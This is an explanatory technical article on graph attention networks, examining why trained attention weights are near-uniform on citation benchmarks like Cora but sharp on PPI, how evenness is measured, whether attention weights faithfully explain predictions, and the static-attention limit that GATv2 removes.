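# Near-uniform attention weights in graph neural networks and their use as explanations

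## How a graph attention layer sets its weights, and how evenness is measured

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Papers and the citations between them form a graph, as do proteins and their interactions. The model computes a vector of numbers for each node by combining the node's own data with data from its neighbours. A graph attention network does this with a weighted average whose weights are learned in training, and people often read those weights as showing which neighbours the model used. But on several standard datasets the trained weights are almost equal, so the network does little more than take a plain average. Whether the weights differ between neighbours is a separate question from whether those differences match what changes the model's prediction.

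### Nodes, features and message passing

Every node has a feature vector. In Cora, a citation network used in much of the research on graph attention, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and the 1,433 features record which words occur in the paper. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes. Node classification is the task of predicting the classes of nodes whose labels were not used in training. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used the labels of only 20 papers per class, 140 out of 2,708, but the words and citations of all the papers. Citeseer and Pubmed are similar citation networks. The other common benchmark, PPI, consists of 24 protein-interaction graphs from different human tissues, and models are usually tested on two graphs that were not used in training.

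Most graph neural networks work by message passing. In each round, or layer, every node combines its own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors, so after two layers its vector depends on nodes up to two edges away. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, notes that the order of the neighbours makes no difference and that all nodes share the same learned parameters. An attention layer therefore computes each edge's weight from the vectors of the two nodes it connects, using one small scoring function for the whole graph, rather than storing a separate weight for each edge.

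### Fixed weights and learned weights

A single formula covers the main designs, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*, set out:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j\Big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the current vector of node $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $N(i)$ is the closed neighbourhood of node $i$, which contains node $i$ and its neighbours. The designs differ in the weights $\alpha_{ij}$.

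In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network, or GCN, the weight is $1/\sqrt{n_i n_j}$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the sizes of the two nodes' closed neighbourhoods. The weight depends only on the nodes' degrees, meaning how many neighbours each has. If $n_i = 4$, a neighbour whose closed neighbourhood has two members gets a weight of 0.35, and a hub whose closed neighbourhood has 100 gets 0.05. These weights need not sum to one.

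*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduces GraphSAGE, which has a simpler rule. Its mean version averages only the neighbours, concatenates the result with the node's own vector, and multiplies by a learned matrix. *SiGMA* (2025) writes the same update with two matrices, one for the node and one for the neighbour average. Hamilton and colleagues also give a variant that averages over the closed neighbourhood, so that $\alpha_{ij} = 1/n_i$, and Li and colleagues use this form for comparison. For the hub above, the weight would be 0.25 instead of the GCN's 0.05, although Hamilton and colleagues describe the difference between the two rules as a minor normalisation constant. Both rules are fixed convolutions, since training changes $W$ but not the weights between nodes.

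Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, made the weights depend on the features. Their layer, known as GAT, first multiplies every node's vector by the shared matrix $W$. For a node $i$ and a member $j$ of its closed neighbourhood, it joins the two transformed vectors end to end and takes the dot product with a learned vector $a$. It then applies LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The result is the attention score:

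$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big)$$

The softmax function turns the scores over one neighbourhood into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The layer then forms the weighted sum in the general formula. (GATv2, a 2022 revision, applies LeakyReLU before the dot product with $a$ rather than after it.) A layer usually runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own $W$ and $a$. It concatenates the heads' outputs, or averages them if it is the last layer. For Cora, Veličković and colleagues used eight heads in the first layer and one in the second.

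If all the weights in a neighbourhood of $n$ nodes equal $1/n$, the GAT update becomes the closed-neighbourhood mean. This differs from the GCN update, whose weights also depend on each neighbour's degree, unless every node in the neighbourhood has the same degree. Veličković and colleagues used this mean as a baseline, giving every pair a constant score, and called it GCN-like.

### From scores to weights

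A node with three neighbours has a closed neighbourhood of four nodes. If their scores are 0.02, 0, −0.01 and 0.01, the exponentials are 1.020, 1, 0.990 and 1.010, which add up to 4.020. Dividing by this sum gives weights of about 0.254, 0.249, 0.246 and 0.251. If the scores are 3, 0, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09 and three ones, so the first node gets a weight of about 0.87 and the others get about 0.043 each.

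Dividing one weight by another cancels the sum, which leaves

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = \exp(e_{ij} - e_{ik})$$

The weights therefore depend only on the differences between scores, so four scores of 100 give the same weights as four scores of 0. Scores that all lie near zero cannot differ by much, so they always give nearly even weights. One neighbour gets twice the weight of another when its score is about 0.69 higher. LeakyReLU shrinks the gaps between negative values. For example, dot products of −1 and −2 become scores of −0.2 and −0.4, and the ratio between the two weights drops from 2.7 to 1.2.

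### Measures of evenness

The most common measure is attention entropy, $H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$. It is zero when one node has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when the $n$ weights are equal. Li and colleagues also recorded the largest difference between any two weights in a neighbourhood. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2018), in *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks*, started from the distance to uniform, which adds up how far each weight lies from $1/n$. A further option, which da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?*, report, is the effective neighbourhood size, $1/\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2$. It equals $n$ for equal weights and one when a single node has everything. For the two neighbourhoods worked out above, the measures come to:

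| Measure | Scores 0.02, 0, −0.01, 0.01 | Scores 3, 0, 0, 0 | Possible range for four nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 1.3862 | 0.529 | 0 to 1.3863 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.0075 | 0.827 | 0 to 1 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.010 | 1.24 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Effective neighbourhood size | 4.00 | 1.31 | 1 to 4 |

Entropy is not very sensitive to differences between weights when it is near its maximum. Weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 have 97% of the maximum entropy, although the first is more than twice the last. So it helps to report the largest difference, or the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, alongside the entropy.

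When a layer has several heads, their weights can also differ from one another. Li and colleagues measure this variation by averaging the weights of all the heads in a layer, taking half the summed absolute difference between each head's weights and that average, and then averaging over heads and nodes. Two heads that each put 0.87 on a different one of four nodes score 0.41. Two heads that put 0.87 on the same node score zero, so a low score is not by itself evidence of even weights. Averaging the heads before measuring evenness can cause the opposite error, making sharp heads look even. If four heads each put 0.87 on a different member of a neighbourhood of four, their average is exactly 0.25 everywhere. The drawing of Cora in *Graph Attention Networks* can hide such differences because the thickness of an edge shows its weights summed over eight heads and both directions.

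### Comparing nodes of different degree

The weights around each node sum to one, so their size depends heavily on how many nodes share them. A node with one neighbour has two weights, one for the neighbour and one for itself, and they average 0.5 whatever the layer has learned. For a node with 100 neighbours, the average is 0.0099. Ranking all the edges of a graph by raw weight therefore puts mostly edges into low-degree nodes at the top.

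Neighbourhood size also affects figures averaged over a whole graph. In the first layer of GATs trained on Cora, Li and colleagues found that the largest weight in a neighbourhood averaged 0.279, while the largest difference within a neighbourhood averaged only 0.006. The 0.279 therefore comes almost entirely from neighbourhoods being small rather than from a preference for one neighbour.

Pooling all the weights of a graph into one distribution causes similar trouble. If one node has a closed neighbourhood of two and another has a closed neighbourhood of eight, both with equal weights, the pooled list has two entries of 0.5 and eight of 0.125. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all the entries are equal, is 0.3. Da Costa and Modenesi report Gini coefficients of 0.34 to 0.40 for first-layer attention weights on Cora. These seem far from uniform, but differences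 in degree probably account for most of the inequality. For a model on the same dataset whose normalisation had stayed at ordinary softmax, they give an effective neighbourhood size of 4.72, which is close to Cora's average closed neighbourhood of about 4.9 nodes.

Entropy needs the same care, because its maximum grows with the size of the neighbourhood. *Understand Graph Attention Network*, a tutorial by Zhang, Li and colleagues for the DGL software library, plots a histogram of all nodes' entropies next to the histogram that equal weights would produce. No node can exceed its own maximum, so the two histograms match exactly only if each node's weights are equal. An alternative is to divide each entropy by its maximum, $\log n$, at least for nodes that have a neighbour. GCN weights need an extra step, so Li and colleagues rescaled them to sum to one before computing an entropy.

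A correction for degree can also go too far. Shanthamallu and colleagues divide the distance from uniform by the node's degree and read a low score as a sign of uniform weights. Because the distance can never exceed 2, however large the neighbourhood, the division pushes the scores of high-degree nodes towards zero. A node with 100 neighbours that puts all its weight on one of them is as uneven as possible, but its distance of 1.98 gives a score of about 0.02. A node with three neighbours and nearly uniform weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 gets about the same score. Dividing by the largest distance possible for that neighbourhood, $2(1 - 1/n)$, avoids the problem and gives 1 for the first node and 0.04 for the second.

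### Homophily and heterophily

How much a model could gain from uneven weights depends on whether a node's neighbours share its class. In a homophilic graph most edges join nodes of the same class, as when papers cite work from their own field, while in a heterophilic graph most edges join different classes. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraudsters in a social network, who rarely connect to other fraudsters. The simplest measure of homophily is edge homophily, the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. It is 0.81 for Cora and 0.05 for the benchmark roman-empire. Node homophily is the fraction of a node's neighbours that share its class, averaged over all nodes.

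Both numbers are misleading when one class is much larger than the rest. In a graph with random edges and similar node degrees, edge homophily is about 0.82 if 90% of nodes belong to one class. Adjusted homophily subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales the result so that a perfectly homophilic graph scores 1. For the two-class "questions" dataset, Platonov and colleagues found an edge homophily of 0.84 and an adjusted homophily of 0.02.

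In a homophilic graph, a plain average mixes mostly nodes of the same class, so learned weights can improve little on it. Selective weights look more useful in a heterophilic graph, although neighbours from other classes can still be informative. If class A always connects to class B, for example, a neighbour's class determines the node's own. Platonov and colleagues measure this with label informativeness, the share of the uncertainty about a node's class that is removed by knowing a neighbour's class. On their synthetic graphs, GAT's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.77 with label informativeness and only 0.17 with adjusted homophily. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) accordingly treats homophily as describing whether similar nodes connect, and leaves dataset difficulty to other measures.

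### What it means to read a weight as an explanation

Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing the learned weights might help with interpretability, but left their interpretation to others. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards for judging an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

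Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness. Attention needs testing too, even though it is part of the model. They regard a heat map of attention weights as a claim about which inputs mattered more. One way to check that claim is erasure, which means removing the inputs with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes, or removing those with the lowest to see whether it stays the same. They also prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes-or-no verdict, because any simplified account of a model will fail on some inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

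Attention weights are an incomplete explanation of a node's prediction, because each neighbour's contribution also depends on the vector that its weight multiplies. A neighbour with a larger weight did not necessarily contribute more, and near-uniform weights do not imply that all the neighbours contributed about equally. Suppose that the four transformed vectors in a neighbourhood are the single numbers 8, 0, 0 and 0, with equal weights. The average is 2. Removing the first node lowers it to 0, and removing any one of the others raises it to 2.67. If all four numbers were 8, the result would be 8 under any weights that sum to 1, including one of 0.87 and three of about 0.043.

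## Even weights on citation networks, sharp weights on protein networks

The most detailed measurements of trained attention weights date from 2019, when Li and colleagues trained GATs on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and PPI, using Veličković and colleagues' released code, and recorded the weights in every head and layer. They trained 100 models for each citation network in its standard form and 10 for every other combination of dataset and task, each from different random starting values.

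Li and colleagues also separated the effects of the dataset and the task. In transductive learning, the model trains with the features and edges of all the nodes but only some of the labels. In inductive learning, the test nodes are absent during training. Earlier work had used transductive tasks for the citation networks and an inductive task for PPI, so a difference in attention could have come from the dataset or the task. Li and colleagues added transductive versions of PPI, with about 5% or 79% of the proteins labelled for training. For inductive versions of the citation networks, they used random walks to extract 120 graphs of up to 100 nodes from each network, and trained on 60% of these graphs.

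### Layers and heads

The histogram of attention entropies looked much like the one for equal weights on all three citation networks, but very different from it on PPI. The table gives the largest difference between two weights in a neighbourhood, averaged over nodes, heads and runs.

| Dataset | Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Transductive | 0.006 | 0.007 | no third layer |
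| Citeseer | Transductive | 0.001 | 0.009 | no third layer |
| Pubmed | Transductive | 0.013 | 0.052 | no third layer |
| PPI | Transductive, 5% labelled | 0.286 | 0.648 | 0.730 |
| PPI | Transductive, 79% labelled | 0.435 | 0.753 | 0.895 |
| Cora | Inductive | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| Citeseer | Inductive | 0.111 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Pubmed | Inductive | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| PPI | Inductive | 0.458 | 0.782 | 0.917 |

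In the last layer of the inductive PPI model, the largest weight in a neighbourhood averaged 0.927, so a typical head used little more than one node. The weight a node gave itself averaged only 0.18 in that layer, which counts against Li and colleagues' suspicion that the heavily weighted node might be the node itself.

The heads also favoured different neighbours. On the measure of variation between heads described earlier, the three layers of the inductive PPI model scored 0.450, 0.539 and 0.647. In the standard PPI model, the highest possible score is 0.75 for the first two layers, which have four heads each, and 0.83 for the last layer, which has six. Rankings of neighbours taken from different heads would therefore often disagree. On Cora the first layer scored 0.004. The second layer scored zero, but this is uninformative because the standard Cora model has only one head there.

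Li and colleagues describe the differences between the transductive and inductive results as minor. That is true of PPI, but in Citeseer's first layer the average largest difference between weights rose from 0.001 to 0.111. These weights are no longer near-uniform, although they are still much more even than those on PPI.

### A comparison with gradients

Li and colleagues also measured each neighbour's contribution with a saliency value computed from gradients. They took the derivative of a node's output vector with respect to a neighbour's input vector and used the magnitude of the resulting matrix as the neighbour's saliency. They then rescaled the saliencies in each neighbourhood to sum to one and computed their entropy. On the citation networks, the entropy histograms for saliency and attention both looked like the histogram for equal weights. On a PPI graph, saliency and attention gave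 clearly different histograms.

The agreement on the citation networks is close to automatic. For a neighbour $j$ other than the node itself, differentiating the GAT update gives

$$\frac{\partial h_i'}{\partial h_j} = \alpha_{ij}\, D_i \big[\, W + s_{ij}\,(W h_j - m_i)\, a_2^{\top} W \,\big]$$

Here $m_i$ is the weighted average before the nonlinearity, $D_i$ contains the slopes of the nonlinearity, $s_{ij}$ is the slope of LeakyReLU (1 or 0.2), and $a_2$ is the half of $a$ that multiplies the neighbour's vector. In the brackets, $W$ is the direct effect of the neighbour's vector on the average, and the other term is its indirect effect through the attention weights.

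If $a_2$ is close to zero, the scores hardly depend on the neighbours and the weights are nearly even. The indirect effect also disappears, so saliencies are proportional to the attention weights. The match on the citation networks therefore adds little evidence that attention is a faithful explanation. On PPI, where the scores vary, the indirect effect can be large, and a neighbour's weight is then a poor guide to how strongly the output responds to that neighbour. Both measures describe the output of one layer, not the model's final prediction. Matching histograms also do not show that the two measures rank the same neighbours highest.

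### Identifying a dataset from its attention

Li and colleagues also tested whether attention statistics are enough to identify which dataset a graph came from. They cut 120 small graphs from each of the four datasets, trained three-layer GATs on them, and described each graph by the means and standard deviations of its attention statistics over 10 runs. A logistic regression classifier trained on 20% of the graphs identified the dataset of the remaining graphs with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. With statistics from only one layer, accuracy was 95.8% for the first layer, 76.2% for the second, and 70.9% for the third.

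In a two-dimensional plot of the statistics, PPI lay far from the citation networks, which became harder to tell apart from one another in deeper layers. If the classifier always recognised PPI, an overall accuracy of 70.9% would mean it was right about 61% of the time on the three citation networks, compared with 33% for guessing.

The result is weaker evidence about learned attention than it looks. Attention weights depend on neighbourhood size, so the classifier may have identified some datasets by their node degrees. Recomputing the same statistics from equal weights would show how much of the accuracy comes from degree, but Li and colleagues do not report this control.

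### Rogue nodes and Robust GAT

Shanthamallu and colleagues had already found near-uniform weights on Cora and Citeseer in 2018, even around nodes with many neighbours. They saw this as a weakness, because a layer that weights all neighbours equally cannot give a misleading one less weight. To test this, they took random nodes from the validation set, deleted all their edges, and connected them to other nodes at random. They created 10 to 60 of these "rogue" nodes on Cora, with 100 edges each, and 40 to 80 on Citeseer, with 500 edges each. They averaged the test accuracy over 20 random versions of each graph.

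Citeseer has 3,327 papers and about 4,700 edges, and the 80 rogue nodes add another 40,000 edges. An average paper then has about 12 rogue neighbours, compared with fewer than three real ones. Even the mildest Citeseer version adds about four times as many edges as the original graph had. A drop in accuracy under these conditions is weak evidence of how accuracy would change on a graph with a few bad edges.

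Shanthamallu and colleagues report better accuracy from a variant called Robust GAT, which adds two penalties to the training loss. One is meant to limit the influence of any single node on the whole graph, and the other to discourage even weights. For $N$ nodes and $K$ heads, the printed formulas are

$$L_{\text{excl}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |A^k_{ij}|, \qquad L_{\text{nonunif}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\big(\|A^k_i\|_0 - \deg(i)\big)$$

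where $A^k_{ij}$ is the attention weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$ in head $k$, and $\|A^k_i\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights in node $i$'s row. The total loss is $L_{\text{GAT}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{excl}} - 0.5\,L_{\text{nonunif}}$.

With softmax, both penalties are constant. All the weights are positive and each row sums to one, so the triple sum is always $NK$ and $L_{\text{excl}}$ is always 1. Because no weight is zero, the number of non-zero weights is always the size of the closed neighbourhood, which is one more than the degree, so $L_{\text{nonunif}}$ is also always 1. The total loss is the ordinary GAT loss minus 0.49. Subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so training proceeds exactly as it would without the penalties.

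The second penalty also has the wrong sign. The loss falls as $L_{\text{nonunif}}$ rises, so with a normalisation that could produce zeros, training would push the layer to use more neighbours rather than fewer. GAT's dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training, does not fix the formulas. If the code applied the penalties after dropout, $L_{\text{excl}}$ would still average 1, and $L_{\text{nonunif}}$ would have no useful gradient because it counts non-zero weights.

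The first penalty is easy to fix. The total weight that a node receives from the others varies from node to node, so squaring these totals before adding them up would penalise influential nodes. If the code used a penalty like this, that could explain why Robust GAT had less even weights and higher accuracy. As printed, the penalties cannot have caused either result, so the experiment does not show that discouraging even weights makes a GAT more robust. The finding that an ordinary GAT learns near-uniform weights does not depend on the penalties.

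### Does homophily explain the even weights?

The usual explanation for the even weights is that linked papers in Cora and Citeseer tend to share a label (homophily), so GAT has little to gain from weighting them unequally, whereas PPI's neighbourhoods are more mixed.

Homophily explains why even weights do little harm, but not necessarily why training produces them. If all the neighbours have the same vector, every set of weights gives the same output, so the training loss is the same whether the weights are even or uneven.

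A stronger version of the argument does imply even weights. Suppose each neighbour's vector is the same class signal plus independent noise of equal size. The variance of the noise in the weighted average is then proportional to $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2$, which is smallest when the weights are equal. For four nodes, equal weights reduce the variance to 25% of the original, while a weight of 0.87 on one node leaves about 76%. But this assumes all the neighbours are equally informative. About a fifth of Cora's edges join papers of different classes, and a layer that could detect those edges would do better to give them less weight.

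Changing the scoring rule while keeping the graph fixed is one test of the explanation. Kim and Oh (2022), in *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood*, compared GAT's original scores with dot-product scores, $e_{ij} = (W h_i)^{\top} W h_j$. For each node, they measured how far the attention weights were from an ideal that splits all the weight equally among neighbourhood members of the node's own class. With the original scores, the distribution of these distances on all the citation networks resembled the one for equal weights across the whole neighbourhood. With dot-product scores, the distances in the last layer were larger, and some nodes were much further from the ideal.

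The graphs and labels were the same in both cases, so homophily alone does not determine whether the weights are even. However, the uneven weights matched the neighbours' classes less well than equal weights did.

The scoring rule matters even before training. Kim and Oh show that, with random starting parameters, the variance of a GAT score is

$$\text{Var}(e_{ij}) = 2F\,\sigma_w^2\,\sigma_a^2\,\mathbb{E}\big(\|h\|^2\big)$$

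where $F$ is the length of the transformed vectors and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the variances of the entries of $W$ and $a$. The corresponding bound for dot-product scores depends on how similar the two nodes' vectors are, and it can grow from layer to layer.

The formula implies that the attention weights in Cora's first layer should be very even before training. A paper contains about 18 of the 1,433 words on average, and the GAT code rescales each paper's features to sum to one, so $\|h\|^2$ is about 0.06. With $F = 8$ and standard starting values, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the weights in a neighbourhood differ by only a percent or two. This rough estimate is close to what Li and colleagues measured after training. The even weights on Cora may therefore be partly left over from initialization, because changing them would have done little to reduce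 the training loss.

PPI is also a weaker contrast to the citation networks than it seems. Kim and Oh's homophily figures for PPI (0.17) and Cora (0.83) measure different things. A protein can have any combination of 121 labels, and the PPI figure is the number of labels two neighbours share, divided by 121. Two proteins with an identical set of 40 labels would therefore score only 0.33. Li and colleagues' comparison includes only one dataset that is not a citation network, and GATs learn near-uniform weights on some heterophilic graphs too.

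### Label scarcity and other differences

Another possible cause is a shortage of labels. Cora's standard split has 140 labelled papers, which may be too few for a model to learn which citations are useful. The PPI results give this some support. When Li and colleagues raised the share of labelled proteins from 5% to 79%, the average largest difference rose from 0.286 to 0.435 in the first layer and from 0.730 to 0.895 in the last, and the heads differed more from one another.

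But with only 5% of the proteins labelled, about the same share as in Cora, the weights were still far less even than on Cora. Training on PPI still had much more information, though, because 5% of PPI is about 2,850 proteins, each with 121 yes-or-no labels.

The inductive citation runs test the effect in the other direction, with more labels. Cora's 72 training graphs contain up to 7,200 labelled nodes, counting repeats. The average largest difference in its first layer rose about tenfold from the standard split, to 0.067, but this is still less than a quarter of the lowest PPI value. Citeseer's first layer changed more than Cora's. Pubmed does not fit the pattern. Its standard split has only 60 labels, the fewest of the three, yet its weights were the least even, and they became more even in the inductive runs. A shortage of labels may therefore contribute to the even weights on Cora and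 Citeseer, but it does not explain most of the gap between the citation networks and PPI.

Besides changing the number of labels, Li and colleagues gave the inductive models three layers instead of two and chose new training settings for them. The small graphs also overlap, because 120 graphs of 100 nodes have 12,000 nodes in total and Cora has only 2,708 papers. Many papers in the test graphs were probably also in the training graphs, so the 88.3% accuracy on inductive Cora does not measure performance on unseen papers.

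The citation and protein models also differ in regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Veličković and colleagues trained their citation models with dropout and a penalty on large parameters, but used neither on PPI. The penalty pulls $W$ and $a$ towards zero, which brings the scores closer together and makes the attention weights more even. Li and colleagues used the same settings for the standard version of each dataset, so part of the difference between Cora and PPI may come from how the models were trained. Training a Cora model without the penalty, and a PPI model with it, would separate the penalty's effect from that of the data.

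### How much does attention help on PPI?

The Deep Graph Library tutorial by Zhang and colleagues reports the same contrast between Cora and PPI. All four of its authors also worked on the 2019 paper, so it is not an independent replication. On Cora, its entropy histograms show that the attention weights are nearly uniform. The tutorial also colours the edges of a small part of the graph by attention weight. These colours seem to show that the model has learned different weights, but they vary largely because nodes of different degree have different average weights.

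The training run printed in the tutorial also stops after only 30 passes over the data, when the loss is 1.88. Guessing evenly among Cora's seven classes gives a loss of 1.95, so anyone who runs this code and plots the attention weights will see the weights of a barely trained model. The 83.7% accuracy that the tutorial lists for GAT on Cora must come from a longer run.

On PPI, Zhang and colleagues compare a GAT with a GCN over 10 runs, using the micro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall over all the labels and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The GAT scored 0.975 and the GCN 0.509. Attention may not account for the whole gap, because the models differ in other ways. The full GAT has several heads, as well as skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

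Kim and Oh compared smaller models of similar size, with two layers, 64 hidden features and no skip connections. GAT scored 0.722, GCN 0.615 and GraphSAGE 0.590, which reduces the gap between GAT and GCN from 47 points to 11. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of learned weights, because a GCN is not the same as a GAT with equal weights. Veličković and colleagues found that a GAT with constant attention scored 0.934 on PPI, compared with 0.973 for the full model.

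### More recent measurements

Most of this evidence is several years old, but newer results for the citation networks agree with it. In August 2026, da Costa and Modenesi reported effective neighbourhood sizes of 4.72 for Cora, 3.69 for Citeseer and 5.43 for Pubmed. Their attention layer can learn a normalisation other than softmax, but it stayed at softmax on all three networks, which makes it equivalent to GATv2. Equal weights would give the maximum effective size, which is about 3.78 for Citeseer and 5.50 for Pubmed based on the average degrees that Kim and Oh list. The measured values on the three networks are 96% to 99% of the maximum.

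Effective neighbourhood size, like entropy, changes little when the weights are nearly equal. If all neighbourhoods were alike, an effective size of 96% of the maximum would correspond to weights with a standard deviation of about 20% of their mean. The Cora weights in this model may therefore have been noticeably less even than those of Li and colleagues, which differed by only a few per cent. The two models had different scoring rules, layer widths and dropout rates, any of which could have caused such a difference.

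*Channel-Attentive Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related pattern in a model that learns a separate weight for each entry of a message. On highly homophilic graphs, a node sent similar messages to all its neighbours, while on heterophilic graphs the messages varied more. This fits the homophily explanation, but the comparison covers only five randomly chosen nodes per dataset and measures how a node's outgoing messages differ rather than how it weights the messages it receives.

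## A scoring rule that ranks neighbours the same way for every node

In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021; ICLR 2022), Brody, Alon and Yahav proved that within one attention head of a GAT, nodes that share neighbours always rank them in the same order. This is true even though a GAT computes each attention score from both the receiving node and its neighbour, so the score seems to measure how relevant the neighbour is to that particular node. The paper also introduced GATv2 to remove this limit.

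### One ranking for the whole graph

If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the halves of $a$ that multiply the receiver's and the neighbour's transformed vectors, the GAT score is LeakyReLU applied to a sum of two terms:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(u_i + v_j), \qquad u_i = a_1^{\top} W h_i, \quad v_j = a_2^{\top} W h_j$$

For a given receiver, $u_i$ is the same for every neighbour. LeakyReLU always increases with its input, and softmax gives higher weights to higher scores, so of two neighbours, the one with the larger $v_j$ gets the larger weight, whatever the receiver. Sorting all the nodes once by $v_j$ therefore gives the order of the weights in every neighbourhood.

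The receiver affects only how much the weights differ. Suppose two neighbours have terms of 1 and −1, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2:

| Receiver term | Sums | Scores | Ratio of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −0.2 | 3.3 |
| −3 | −2 and −4 | −0.4 and −0.8 | 1.5 |

All three receivers give the same neighbour the largest weight, but the last one's weights are much closer to equal. Its sums are both negative, so LeakyReLU shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 0.4.

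The gap between two neighbours' scores can therefore differ by at most a factor of five from one receiving node to another. If two neighbours have nearly equal weights at one node, they have fairly similar weights at every other node they share. For example, if one node gives neighbour A 2% more weight than neighbour B, no other node in the graph can give A more than about 10% more weight than B.

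The ranking also includes the receiving node, which belongs to its own closed neighbourhood. If A and B are connected and A has the larger neighbour term, both nodes give A more weight than B, so a single GAT head cannot make two connected nodes each give their own vector more weight than the other's.

### GATv2 and dynamic attention

Brody and colleagues call this static attention. Formally, a scoring rule is static if, for every setting of its parameters, the same node scores at least as high as all the others for every receiver. A rule is dynamic if, for any assignment of one preferred node to each receiver, some setting of the parameters gives every receiver's preferred node the highest score. Some rules are neither static nor dynamic.

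GATv2 changes the order of the operations:

$$e_{ij} = a^{\top}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

GAT takes the dot product with $a$ before applying LeakyReLU, so the nonlinearity acts on a single number. In GATv2, LeakyReLU comes first and acts on each entry of a vector. The receiver helps determine which entries are positive and keep their full size, and which are negative and shrink. A difference between two neighbours can therefore count fully for one receiver and only a fifth as much for another.

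Suppose the vector has two entries and $a = (1, 1)$. Neighbour A contributes $(1, -1)$ and neighbour B contributes $(-1, 1)$. For a receiver that contributes $(3, -3)$, the sums are $(4, -4)$ for A and $(2, -2)$ for B, which give scores of 3.2 and 1.6. For a receiver that contributes $(-3, 3)$, the scores are 1.6 for A and 3.2 for B. The first receiver therefore gives A about five times B's weight, and the second gives B about five times A's. GAT adds the entries before applying LeakyReLU, which would make all four scores zero.

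Brody and colleagues prove that GATv2 is dynamic for any set of distinct node vectors. Their proof uses the universal approximation theorem, which says that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. In *KAA*, Fang, Gao and colleagues (2025) object that real scoring functions have limited width, so the theorem overstates how well they can rank neighbours. They also find the distinction between static and dynamic too coarse, because it considers only the top-ranked neighbour and most newer scoring rules already count as dynamic. They propose maximum ranking distance instead, which is an upper bound on how far a rule's ranking of all the neighbours can be from the desired one.

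Neither approach measures how much the weights differ. A layer whose weights varied by a thousandth could still be dynamic if its ranking of neighbours depended on the receiving node.

The theorem also does not cover the version of GATv2 in the main comparisons, where Brody and colleagues used the same matrix $W'$ for the receiver and the neighbour to keep GATv2 from having more parameters than GAT. The score then depends only on $h_i + h_j$, so $e_{ij} = e_{ji}$, and this version is not dynamic for three or more nodes. Suppose node 1 should rank node 2 highest, node 2 should rank node 3 highest, and node 3 should rank node 1 highest. This requires $e_{12} > e_{13}$, $e_{23} > e_{12}$ and $e_{13} > e_{23}$, which is impossible. The shared matrix still allows rankings that depend on the receiver, as in the two-entry example, but not every combination of them. Brody and colleagues write on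 their project page that GATv2 needs no additional parameters, which is true only of this restricted version.

### The dictionary-lookup experiment

Brody and colleagues designed a problem called DictionaryLookup to test whether the limit matters. Each graph has $k$ key nodes and $k$ query nodes, and every query node is connected to every key node. A key node has an attribute, such as a letter, and a value, such as a number. A query node has only an attribute, and the model has to predict the value of the key with the same attribute. The pairing of attributes and values changes from graph to graph, so memorising it does not help.

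One layer is enough if each query node can put most of its weight on the matching key. A GAT head cannot do this, because all the query nodes have the same neighbours and the head ranks them in the same order for every node. Brody and colleagues found that, with ten keys, every query node gave its highest weight to the eighth key.

They trained a separate model for each value of $k$, using 80% of the graphs for training and 20% for testing. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data. With eight heads it did, but its test accuracy was poor. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both sets with a single head, even with 100 keys.

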